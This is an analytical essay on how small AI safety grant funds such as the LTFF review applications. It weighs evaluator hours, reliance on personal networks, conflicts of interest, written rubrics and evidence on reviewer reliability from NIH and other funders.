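A reader of Zhang's post called it "the elephant in the room" that work as important as choosing grants was done part-time. Caleb Parikh gave the LTFF's answer four years later in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He argued that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about the field. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they seldom learn firsthand what works. Without many years of earlier experience, they rarely know an area well enough to back a promising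 idea that others overlook or look down on. They can also be slow to change their minds, partly because of earlier commitments to the community. The LTFF had therefore relied largely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded.

This is also why Parikh doubted that evaluator hours were the main limit on giving at a much larger scale. He thought it mattered more that the field get better at noticing neglected considerations and acting on them decisively. Since he also valued dedicated staff for small grants, his argument is a reason for a small fund to want practitioners' judgement, but not to think it has enough of their time.

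*A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, an earlier appeal to donors, also presented the part-time team as a strength. The fund always had several managers who knew AI safety well, usually including people working in the field, and rotating them brought in different perspectives.

Hazell agrees that full-time grantmakers may not go as deep as they would like and have to defer to others a good deal, but he thinks they also learn from the job. A grant can be obviously good to someone who has spent months on a sub-area but not at all obvious to the senior person who has to approve it. He also found that even a week or so of shallow investigation could turn up exciting opportunities in an area his team had never properly examined. That suggests some good ideas go unfunded because nobody is paying attention, rather than because nobody has deep enough views.

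Zhang had made a similar concession in 2022. He suspected that some specialist staff at Open Philanthropy knew their subfields well enough to spot excellent opportunities that LTFF managers normally couldn't. All three writers value close knowledge of a field but differ over which job provides it. A practitioner's advantage is also narrower than Parikh's account might suggest. An interpretability researcher has no more practical experience of antitrust law than a full-time grantmaker. The fund had about five managers and received applications on everything from model internals to policy, so many proposals would have gone to someone who worked on something else.

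The case for brief reviews is also in some tension with the case for practitioners. Michael Plant, another reader of Zhang's post, asked how often grantmakers agree. He reasoned that if everyone can recognise the top grants, less busy people could choose much the same ones and have time left to give applicants feedback. Zhang broadly accepted this. He believed that LTFF managers usually agreed about grants, partly because they were right and partly because the fund tended to select people who reasoned alike. A fund doesn't need to compete with research teams for its managers if good applications are easy to recognise. But if only practitioners can recognise them quickly, brief review works only as long as practitioners are willing to do it, and at the LTFF they kept leaving.

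EA Funds has now chosen full-time staff. When it launched the Transformative AI Fund, it cited its Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success it attributed mainly to Karolina Sarek taking a full-time role and hiring a strong team. This is weak evidence that full-time work made the difference, because the animal fund gained a capable leader and more staff at the same time. The new fund's head, Lowe Lundin, has run an AI grants programme and co-founded a nonprofit, so he has practical experience. Parikh's worry applies more to what happens after several years away from such work, which won't be known until then.

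### How far to trust a first impression

The calculation above assumes that managers know how uncertain they are. If a manager believes that the standard deviation after a first reading is 0.5, but it is really 1, five hours of review on a $40,000 grant at the bar are worth twice as much as the manager thinks. For a grant that looks 0.75 away from the bar, they are worth about $2,100 instead of $86, which is 24 times as much. Overconfident managers therefore underestimate the value of review by the largest factor when the decision seems obvious.

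Zhang's premise that the best grants are far better than the rest makes searching attractive, but it also makes a careless rejection a bigger loss. An application might look 0.75 below the bar but have a 2% chance of being ten times as good as the bar. Rejecting it is still correct on average. But a five-hour review that recognised half of those exceptional cases, without mistaking ordinary ones for them, would be worth $3,600, or $720 an hour.

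Some excellent grants do look ordinary at first. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, on a training programme now called MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. In 2019 it was a side project of students affiliated with a Stanford initiative, and Berger's organisation gave it $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now takes around 100 people at a time, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger says that many of his organisation's most important grantees had similarly unpromising beginnings. This is a reason not to rely on how impressive an applicant looks, but it isn't evidence that funders miss such projects, because this one was funded. Projects that every funder turned down would be more informative, but they are much harder to trace.

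Zhang thought that if one grantmaker missed an excellent grant, another would probably make it. This is less reassuring for small grants. In the 2023 question session, Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Other funders existed, but according to *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, the LTFF was sometimes the only place technical researchers applied to, so a quick rejection could easily be final for them.

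Applicants may also adapt to quick reviews. If a fund decides on first impressions, applicants have a reason to focus on making a good one, and some people are better at writing applications than at doing the work. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises giving up a little value to avoid being easy to exploit, for instance by not rewarding people who bring up a request only once it is urgent. Hazell met fewer dishonest applicants than he had expected, but the funder he worked at investigated proposals and had senior staff approve them, so his experience may not apply to a fund that mostly skims.

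Zhang conceded that his argument assumes a competent evaluator and an organisation that isn't badly wrong about its priorities. He didn't think longer reviews would fix either problem. Spending ten hours on an application doesn't turn a poor judge of grants into a good one, and it teaches them little about their own weaknesses. He expected managers to learn more from senior colleagues, other people in the community, and careful study of how past grants turned out.

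That is plausible, but a fund that saves hours by reviewing briefly needs to spend some of them checking whether its quick decisions were good. In the same question session, in September 2023, Oliver Habryka said the LTFF had been so overwhelmed with requests in recent months that its managers hadn't had much time to discuss grants with one another. They were making quick decisions without much of the feedback that, by Zhang's account, would have told them whether they were making those decisions well.

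## The case that recruitment and procedure matter more than hours

Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote in the comments under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* in August 2023 that the fund's managers had very little time, little training or guidance, and a fair amount of power. She thought that in their hurried decisions they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, which made applicants they already knew much more likely to get money. In her view, the fund found it easy to support effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community with an interest in clear reasoning), but was much less likely to notice a promising outsider.

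Kagan had left because, after FTX collapsed, she was busy on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then hosted EA Funds. She didn't return, because she had come to doubt a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. She wanted the fund to recruit from a wider pool, hire managers with more time and less expertise, and support them better. She added that she hadn't done the hiring herself and could be wrong about the pool.

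Kagan's account partly agrees with the view that evaluator hours are the main shortage, since she blamed lack of time for much of the problem. The two views differ on what more managers would achieve. If she is right, adding five busy researchers from the same circles would mostly bring faster answers for people those circles already know.

### Why busy managers rely on people they know

Managers can end up preferring known applicants without any favouritism. A manager who has worked with an applicant, or can message someone who has, has evidence that an application form can't provide. A sensible manager gives weak evidence less weight, so an equally good stranger tends to get a lower score.

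Suppose applicants' quality follows a bell curve and the funding bar is one standard deviation above the average. Suppose also that the manager's evidence accounts for 80% of the variance in quality among known applicants but only 30% among strangers, and that the manager correctly adjusts for this difference. The manager would approve about 13% of known applicants and 3% of strangers, even though the two groups are equally good. Among applicants one standard deviation above the bar, the manager would approve 93% of the known ones and only 19% of the strangers. These percentages are illustrative, but even an unbiased manager could produce a gap this large.

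More hours would narrow this gap if managers spent them learning about applicants they don't know. Recruiting managers from different professions or countries could also narrow it, without extra hours. Five such managers would recognise more of the applicants between them than five from one community, who know many of the same people.

Relying on other people's impressions also spreads mistakes. Kagan said that the LTFF was more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation when considering new organisations with large budgets. If one funder misjudges an applicant and others defer to it, the applicant may receive several rejections based on one opinion. That weakens Zhang's assurance that another grantmaker would probably fund an excellent project that the first one missed.

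### What it costs to vet a stranger

The same complaint had come up in 2019, when a critic of the LTFF's spring round argued that EA Funds shouldn't hire managers who lacked the time to vet people they didn't already know. Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, replied that they did vet strangers, within limits. He said most proposals required a lot of skill, and he thought that if a manager knew only what was in the application, interviewing the applicant, collecting references and analysing the case would take at least five more hours, and often ten. He expected the average grant of this kind to do more harm than good without that work.

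Habryka estimated that the extra work for 100 applications would take 250 to 500 hours, on top of the roughly 80 hours the round already took. He said this would have been a full-time job for two or three of the five managers during the review period, which lasted about a month. Assuming managers rejected about 50 applications early, he lowered this to roughly two full-time people.

His arithmetic seems to halve the work twice. At five to ten hours each, 100 applications need 500 to 1,000 hours, so 250 to 500 hours is already the total for 50. Adding the existing 80 hours to that total gives 330 to 580 hours, or two to four people working full-time for a month.

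The critic thought it reasonable for two people to spend a month distributing nearly $1 million. The monetary cost would have been reasonable, since 500 hours at the $60 an hour that the LTFF later paid comes to $30,000, about 3% of the grants. Habryka objected that very few people had both a record of good judgement in this area and no other full-time job. He expected a rule requiring such long hours to drive those people away and make decisions much worse.

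Another commenter proposed spending about 5% of the fund's money on staff, including a permanent secretariat. The secretariat would run the rounds, answer questions and ask applicants for information the managers lacked. It might also remove applications clearly outside the fund's scope and send rejected applicants brief feedback. Habryka thought hiring someone part-time for interviews and background research was plausibly right, but he didn't know who would manage that person or whether the benefit would justify the salary.

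The proposal looks better at the LTFF's later size. Five per cent of the $9.1 million it granted in the year or so to March 2023 is $455,000, which would pay for about 7,600 hours at $60 an hour. That is nearly six times what five managers would contribute in a year at five hours a week each. A secretariat might also avoid part of the problem Bergal had with weaker evaluators, whose summaries she couldn't trust. She would have needed to check an assistant's verdict on an applicant, but an assistant's notes from a call with a former supervisor are useful even if the assistant is a poor judge of research. SoGive's team found that video calls with applicants often added something that wasn't on the form.

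By early 2023 the LTFF didn't have enough staff to meet Habryka's standard. If managers rejected half of the 90 or so monthly applications at a glance and half of the rest came from strangers, vetting those strangers properly would have taken 110 to 225 hours a month, more than the roughly 108 hours managers had for all their fund work. So they were probably either approving some strangers on less evidence than Habryka thought safe, or mostly funding people they could learn about quickly. Kagan's description fits the second possibility. Approving strangers on less evidence would be alarming only if Habryka's guess about harm was right, and he gave no outcomes to support it.

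### Formal criteria and outside experience

Jason Green-Lowe criticized how AI safety funders work more broadly. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington that stopped operating in 2025 after five funders, including the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, declined to support it. In the last of seven forum posts that year, he argued that these funders lacked experience of mainstream philanthropy and made decisions too informally.

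Green-Lowe looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of all five funders on LinkedIn and in their official biographies. He found one person with a decade of fundraising experience at a mainstream charity and a few others who had worked at ordinary nonprofits, but no one who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He argued that staff in other fields can learn by seeing which grants succeed, as a malaria funder can by watching infection rates. AI governance offers little such feedback, so an inexperienced grantmaker could repeat a mistake for years without finding out.

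He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 US counties. Each application received points under a written rubric, such as up to 8 for providing the promised number of apartments and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and the organisers published the results. He wanted AI safety funders to publish weighted criteria too. A grantmaker could still overrule the total score, but would have to write down why.

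The LTFF's scores from −5 to +5 didn't satisfy Green-Lowe, because a manager could give a score without explaining it. When he asked one LTFF manager about formal criteria, the manager said that no functional fund had them, and that the LTFF deliberately chose people with different principles. Green-Lowe's examples from other foundations show that the claim about other funds was wrong. The managers' different principles are a reasonable argument against a single set of weights, but each manager could still publish their own, as Green-Lowe suggested.

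CAIP's rejections gave Green-Lowe a personal stake, but the letters he published support part of his complaint. Open Philanthropy said it applied its six published criteria holistically, and its letter to CAIP gave reasons but no scores or benchmarks. The LTFF sent a form rejection and blamed the volume of applications. Some other LTFF applicants reportedly heard that an unnamed person had vetoed them, or that their project carried serious risks the fund couldn't explain, and applicants can't correct factual mistakes in assessments like these.

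The replies were mostly about hiring. Habryka wrote that very few competent people wanted to be full-time grantmakers. Many would advise or work about ten hours a week, but he said a fund needed almost as long to assess a part-timer's judgement as a full-time hire's. In return it got a quarter of the working hours, and part-timers tended to leave sooner. He added that worries about self-dealing made it hard to pay competitive salaries. Another commenter said that a larger team also needed managers, who were even harder to assess.

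Green-Lowe asked in reply whether a fund could hire full-time staff from mainstream foundations to examine budgets, staffing and performance targets, and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers. That would work better for evaluating a policy group like CAIP than a graduate asking for a six-month stipend, who has hardly any budget or staff to examine. The difficult question about the graduate is whether they can do the research.

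The same difference limits how far his rubric can carry over. A homeless shelter can show last year's results when it applies for renewal, but a first-time researcher has none. A fund could award points for degrees and publications, which might help an outsider with good credentials and hurt one without them. It could also ask managers to score the person, the plan, the theory of change and the risk of harm separately. That would take a few minutes per application and would later let the fund check which scores had predicted outcomes.

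Written criteria don't guarantee fairness, however. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score five criteria separately under a system introduced in 2009, partly to curb bias. Elena Erosheva and colleagues examined scores from 2014 to 2016 and found that Black investigators received worse preliminary scores on all five criteria, even after accounting for career stage and scientific field, according to Lab Manager's *Preliminary Criterion Scores Do Not Help Counteract Racial Gap in NIH Grant*. The separate scores did not reduce the gap in overall ratings. This evidence concerns race rather than personal networks, but it should lower expectations that a rubric would remove bias from reviewers' judgements, since reviewers can apply the same bias to each criterion.

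### Does closeness inform or bias?

Kagan treated reliance on networks as a fault, but a manager who knows an applicant's work may judge it better. The economist Danielle Li tried to separate this expertise from bias at the NIH. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, her 2013 draft, used 93,558 applications and the names of the reviewers at each committee meeting. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

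Better scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants would not separate closeness from quality. To separate them, Li used the fact that NIH committees have both permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary ones. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members review more applications and have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

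She also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Applicants for these large grants had often nearly finished the research they proposed, and many published it even without the grant. Li therefore measured a proposal's quality by counting citations to papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1%. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, the same gain an applicant would get from a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees were over 50% more responsive to quality when a permanent member knew the applicant's work, so this familiarity could hurt weak applicants.

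Li then estimated that if committees had treated these applicants as strangers, about 2,500 applications would have had a different outcome, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

This is the best evidence available on the question, and it counts against excluding everyone who knows an applicant's work. It offers less support for relying on friends, because NIH rules already bar coauthors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on an application. Li was therefore measuring intellectual closeness after the NIH had removed most personal ties. In *Information Advantage or Bias Related to Social Ties* (2022), Koichiro Onishi and Hideo Owan studied ties that were often more personal, such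 as sharing a department or having applied for a grant together. They found that reviewers of Japanese research grant applications from 2005 to 2016 gave higher scores where such ties existed, even after accounting for the quality of the proposal. Inside knowledge could explain part of that, but the finding is at least consistent with Kagan's worry.

An average NIH meeting also had 30 reviewers, so one person's enthusiasm for an applicant was diluted. Both the benefit and the harm of a reviewer's closeness to an applicant could be much larger at the LTFF, where a single manager did most reviews. Li found that even with five written criteria and a full committee vote, the bottom quarter to a third of NIH committees were less likely to fund an application the better it was.

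Li's estimate also leaves out people who never apply. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she gave the example of a minority student, or one at a rural university, who sees a clubby field and decides not to enter it. She made a related point to Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*: researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and their applications. This matters more for a small-grant fund than for the NIH, because much of the purpose of small grants is to bring new people into the field.

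### When a manager should step aside

Linch Zhang reached a conclusion similar to Li's from experience. In his 2022 lessons for junior grantmakers, he wrote that conflicts of interest were unavoidable because the community was so small, and that the manager with a conflict was often the one who knew most about the project. If that manager always stepped aside, the fund would make worse decisions and the other managers would have to spend time learning about the project.

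Zhang at first recused himself over even small conflicts of interest. He later decided that he would always recuse himself for romantic relationships, very probably for someone he worked or lived with, and probably for close friends. For weaker ties, by default he disclosed the relationship and stayed involved. He also avoided becoming too friendly with grantees, which would have created new conflicts.

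These rules are looser than the NIH's for former colleagues and collaborators. They also depend on other people reading the disclosure and taking it into account. LTFF managers used to flag possible conflicts in the spreadsheet where they all voted, which gave several colleagues the chance to object. Once the fund stopped voting on most applications, a disclosure might reach only Bergal. Recusal had also become harder, because the replacement might need another five to ten hours to learn what the first manager knew.

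One compromise is for the conflicted manager to write down what they know about the applicant while someone else gives the score. This doesn't entirely remove the bias, because a manager who is friends with the applicant still chooses which facts to mention. Li told the American Economic Association that getting reviewers' information without their conflicts was much harder than excluding those reviewers.

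### Could funds recruit more widely?

Muehlhauser's remark about Coefficient Giving's success with founders from outside its networks gives some support to Kagan's side, because it suggests that good people exist where funders don't usually look. But full-time staff had searched for those founders, so the remark doesn't show that a small fund could widen its search without much staff time.

Muehlhauser disagreed with Scott Alexander's understanding, which came from Hazell, that Coefficient needed evaluators with about six years' experience. He named four people on his team whom Coefficient had hired straight from university or around graduate school, and wrote that all four moved large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. They worked under experienced managers, though, and he said that Coefficient could take on only so many such hires before it needed more managers.

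The LTFF's own attempts had mixed results. Parikh wrote in reply to Bergal's post that hiring people he was less excited about had made him less keen to recruit managers close to the bar, but more keen to create junior positions and add management. He thought that using assistant managers had generally worked well at the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund. This arrangement is close to what Kagan wanted, except for who would have the final say.

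Joel Becker, a regrantor at Manifund, asked why the LTFF found recruiting so hard when Manifund and FTX's foundation had found part-time grantmakers easily. Bergal answered that regrantors chose the grants that most excited them and worked on their own schedule, while LTFF managers had to evaluate whatever applications arrived. She guessed that if the LTFF switched to the regrantors' system, it would by default miss many of the good grants that came through its application form. So a fund could recruit evaluators from a wide pool and still neglect applicants they didn't know, if the evaluators were free to fund people they did know.

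### What data would settle it

Comparing the average results of grantees the manager knew with those of strangers would be misleading. In the earlier example, an unbiased manager's known grantees would average about 0.45 standard deviations above the bar and the strangers about 0.22, because weak evidence rarely puts a stranger far above it. A donor might conclude from this gap that the fund should support even fewer strangers, although the manager had already discounted them correctly.

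A better test compares known grantees with strangers who received the same score. If the known grantees did worse, managers had been too generous to people they knew. If both groups did equally well, managers had used their knowledge only as evidence. To run this test, a fund would need to record, when it scored each application, whether the manager or a trusted contact knew the applicant. It would also need people who didn't know the grantees to rate the results. Outsiders couldn't fully run the test on the LTFF's public records, partly because 11% of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it didn't report publicly.

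The LTFF's 820 or so grants could reveal only a large bias. If half the grantees were known and about half of all grants succeeded, the comparison could reliably detect a difference in success rates of about 10 percentage points. With only the 200 grants near the bar, the difference would have to be about 20 points. An effect as small as the half-point that Li found at the NIH would be too small to detect.

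A fund would need an experiment to separate the effect of recruitment from that of hours. It could randomly choose half of 200 strangers who had passed a first reading and give them the five to ten hours of interviews and reference checks that Habryka recommended. At $60 an hour, this would cost $30,000 to $60,000. If the fund approved many more of the vetted strangers than of the others, and they went on to do well, lack of time had been keeping good applicants out. If approvals barely changed, a manager from outside the community could score the same vetted files without seeing the fund's decisions. If that manager wanted to fund many applicants the fund had rejected, this would suggest that recruitment mattered, though the fund would have to support some of them to learn who was right.

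## Does more review lead to better decisions?

A fund with more evaluator hours can use them in three ways. One manager can study an application for longer, which can turn up facts that a quick reading missed. Several managers can judge it independently, which reduces the influence of one person's quirks. Managers can also discuss it before deciding, so that one who knows something important can tell the others. AI safety funders have published very little on which of these works, so most of the evidence comes from academic science.

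### How far reviewers agree

Researchers who study grant review usually measure its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications rather than from the choice of reviewer or chance. Reliability ranges from 0, where one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's, to 1, where every reviewer gives the same application the same score.

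In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The average of the three to five reviews that applications typically received had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

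Some results from the NIH look much worse. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used scores from 412 scientists who re-reviewed 48 real proposals. It estimated that even the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

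However, the NIH had eventually funded all the proposals in both studies. When every proposal is fairly good, the differences between them are small compared with reviewers' errors. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three across 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities. When they kept only the best-rated two-thirds, the estimated reliability fell to zero.

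The higher figures better indicate how well a small fund's managers can sort all applications, including the hopeless ones. The lower figures are closer to what happens once managers have rejected those, when extra review is most likely to change a decision. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap may be chance, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one.

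### What a second or third reviewer adds

If reviewers are equally good and make independent mistakes, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their average score:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers. If r is 0.2, the combined reliability is about 0.43 with three reviewers and about 0.71 with ten.

Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, showed how to convert reliability into an error rate. They assumed that applicants' true quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, then calculated the fraction of selected applicants who would not truly be among the best. This fraction depends only on the reliability and the share of applicants selected. The table applies their method to a fund that approves 30% of applications, as the LTFF did, with a single-reviewer reliability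 of 0.2. The last column gives the average true quality of the funded applicants, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Independent reviewers | Reliability | Grants outside the true best 30% | Average quality of funded applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 44% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 39% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 34% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 26% | 0.98 |

A fund that chose grantees at random would get 70% of its grants wrong by this standard, and the average quality of its grantees would be 0, compared with 1.16 for a fund with perfect judgement. The second and third reviewers together add 0.24 to average quality, slightly more than the next seven combined. Many of the "wrong" grants go to applicants just outside the best 30%, so the errors are less serious than the rates suggest. But Bartoš and Martinková describe such figures as a lower bound on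 the true error rate, since reviewers may also share a mistaken idea of what a good application looks like.

*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a 2022 review of the evidence, reports that the ideal number of reviewers in an NIH simulation was four. It suggests at least three as a realistic compromise, but says smaller funders may struggle to find even two. At the LTFF in early 2023, three one-hour reviews of each of the 90 monthly applications would have taken 270 hours, and managers had about 108 hours available. If one manager had first rejected half of the applications at a glance, three reviews of the rest would have taken 135 hours. The fund could have done this with about two more people.

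### Does longer study help?

Some of the Norwegian reviewers had roles that required more in-depth reviews. Hesselberg and colleagues found that these reviewers' scores differed from one another about 6% less than those of ordinary panel members. If all disagreement is error, a 6% reduction would raise a single reviewer's reliability from 0.20 to only about 0.22, whereas averaging two reviewers' scores would raise reliability to 0.33. The comparison with ordinary panel members is rough because the funders didn't assign reviewers to these roles at random.

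Reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and much more of it came from how individual reviewers reacted to particular applications. This may explain why the effect was so small. A manager who rereads an application may correct a hasty judgement, but one who finds agent foundations unpromising will probably still find it unpromising after five hours of review.

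*Applicants as reviewers* (2026) is the closest thing to a recent trial of lighter review. It compared a panel with a system in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Applicants spent an average of 76 minutes on each review and panellists spent 39, but the average scores were almost the same, at 5.8 and 5.9. This is weak evidence that shorter reviews are just as good, because the panellists scored only the 70 shortlisted proposals out of 140, and because two groups can give the same average score while preferring different proposals.

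More importantly, these studies mostly concern people judging a written proposal. A fund manager can also interview the applicant or call a former supervisor, which is how Habryka expected to spend the extra five to ten hours on a stranger. Three managers who read the same proposal will all miss whatever it leaves out. For an applicant with little finished work, a phone call could help more than a second reader, even if several more hours with the proposal would not.

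### What discussion does

For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels and gave them applications from a shared pool of 25. Three reviewers scored each application before their panel met, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, average agreement within panels rose from 0.09 to 0.67, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

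Discussion can lead two panels to different scores for the same application. In one case, the reviewers in both panels started with an average score of 3, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. One panel stayed at 3. In the other, the three reviewers were ready to give a 4 after discussion, until the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious concerns. One reviewer then moved to 5, and the other two immediately followed.

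Only 12 applications went to discussion in more than one panel, so the fall in agreement between panels could be partly chance. But Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Meetings had little disagreement to resolve in the European Union's Marie Curie research grants, because small groups of reviewers already agreed closely before they met, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015).

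Discussion can still help managers share facts. If one manager knows that an applicant abandoned an earlier project, the others should hear about it. But the group may also adopt one person's taste and mistake the resulting agreement for confirmation. Managers can reduce that risk by writing down their own scores before they talk.

### An experiment with AI safety grants

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) tested whether six researchers who knew the field could agree on what nine grants had achieved. Most of them spent two to three hours on the whole exercise. Several of the grants were far larger than a small fund would make, but others were for $100,000 or $150,000.

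The participants first estimated the grants' relative value twice, once by comparing pairs of grants and once by comparing each grant with a reference grant of a similar kind. They gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right answer. Five people completed both methods, which produced 45 pairs of ranges, each pair from one person's two estimates of the same grant. In 19 of those pairs, the ranges did not overlap.

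The evaluators judged the grants four years later, when they knew something about how the projects had turned out. Fund managers don't have that information when they read a proposal. If people can't give consistent answers even with hindsight, two managers reading the same proposal will probably differ at least as much.

After an hour's discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped, but some were so wide that the overlap showed little agreement. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, one person's range on a common scale was 48 to 90, another's was −16 to 54, and a third's was 0.1 to 1,000. There was more agreement about how value was spread across the grants, with many participants thinking one grant accounted for most of the total and several others were close to worthless. This partly supports Zhang's view that the best grants are far better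 than the rest, though participants disagreed about whether some grants had done harm.

Sempere considered the participants' agreement weak evidence of accuracy. They may have converged because of social pressure or because they learned from one another. They were also his friends and colleagues, and his briefing had included some of his own opinions. He suggested asking a separate group to make its own estimates and comparing the two sets. The exercise took about 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant, roughly the time small funds have typically given an application. For important decisions, he recommended slower methods that spell out each step by which a project might reduce risk.

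### Agreement is not accuracy

Two hiring managers who both favour graduates of famous universities will agree more often, whether or not those graduates do better work. Forscher and colleagues found that NIH reviewers agreed most when rating the investigator, possibly because they could count publications and past grants. Counting produces consistent scores, but those scores may not predict whether the proposed research is good.

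Disagreement can also be useful. In Norway, reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than others, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. This may be because specialists notice difficult issues on which informed people differ. A fund that hired managers who think alike could get more consistent scores but make worse decisions. So Zhang's impression that LTFF managers usually agreed is little evidence of whether they were right.

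A better check is whether scores predict what grantees later do. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined this for more than 130,000 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* (2015) adds that a grant with a score 10 points worse was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent.

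The relationship held after Li and Agha accounted for applicants' publications, past grants and institutions. This matters because a funder could seem good at spotting promising research just by ranking applicants' universities, without reading their proposals, as *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated version of the paper, explains. The result suggests that reviewers were learning something from the proposals themselves.

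*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in this dataset that scored in the best 20 percentiles. Within this group, better scores were still associated with more publications and citations, but they explained only about 1% of the variation.

The two findings are compatible. Grants with better scores can do noticeably better on average, even though scores barely predict how any one grant will do. If scores and output both followed bell curves, a relationship as weak as the one Fang and colleagues found would let a funder pick the more productive of two grants only about 53% of the time. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders*, which covered 117 research groups, found almost no correlation between scores and the groups' later publications.

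These studies suggest a limit on what heavier review can achieve, although they didn't compare it with lighter review. The NIH already uses several expert reviewers and a panel discussion, and it still struggles to rank good proposals against one another. A small fund has little reason to expect a few more hours of review to do much better. Fang and colleagues accepted that reviewers can generally separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, but the studies couldn't test this because they included only funded grants. They also measured success mainly by publications and citations, which are poor measures of whether a project made AI safer.

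### One manager and a chair

By 2023, most LTFF applications got a review from one manager and a second look from Bergal. Suppose a manager's reliability was 0.2 and each manager would approve 30% of applications. A second manager who independently reviewed the applications the first had approved would approve only about 38% of them, compared with 30% if the second chose at random. With the reliability of 0.34 that Erosheva and colleagues found across the full range of NIH applications, the second manager would approve about 45%. At either level of reliability, applicants' chances would depend heavily on which manager they got.

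The chair's second look helps less than an independent review would. If she starts from the manager's summary, she will share some of the manager's mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging their scores raises reliability from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.33 for two independent reviewers. She could make her view more independent by quickly scoring the application before reading the summary. The reliability calculation leaves out other ways she may help, such as noticing a risk the manager missed or knowing why another funder said no.

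It is hard to know how closely academic figures match those of a small AI safety fund. In Norway, the amount requested had no clear effect on how much reviewers disagreed, so a grant's small size doesn't necessarily make it harder to judge. Some academic awards are also about as small. *A new approach to grant review assessments* describes a biomedical programme with two-year awards of $100,000 to $150,000, in which two reviewers scored each application before a panel meeting. But first-time AI safety applicants often lack a track record, which is what NIH reviewers agreed on most. The LTFF's applicants also ranged from students to experienced researchers, and large differences in quality are easier to see. These effects push reliability in opposite directions, and the LTFF never published an estimate of its reviewers' reliability.

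### Testing it with blind double review

A fund could cheaply measure how reliable its reviews are by having a second manager score a random sample of 100 applications that passed initial screening, without seeing the first manager's assessment or score. At one hour per application and the LTFF's old rate of $60 an hour, this would cost $6,000. The correlation between the two sets of scores would estimate the reliability of a single review to within about 0.2, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.6 but not from 0.3. The LTFF's old voting records would be a poor substitute because managers often saw the PI's assessment before they voted.

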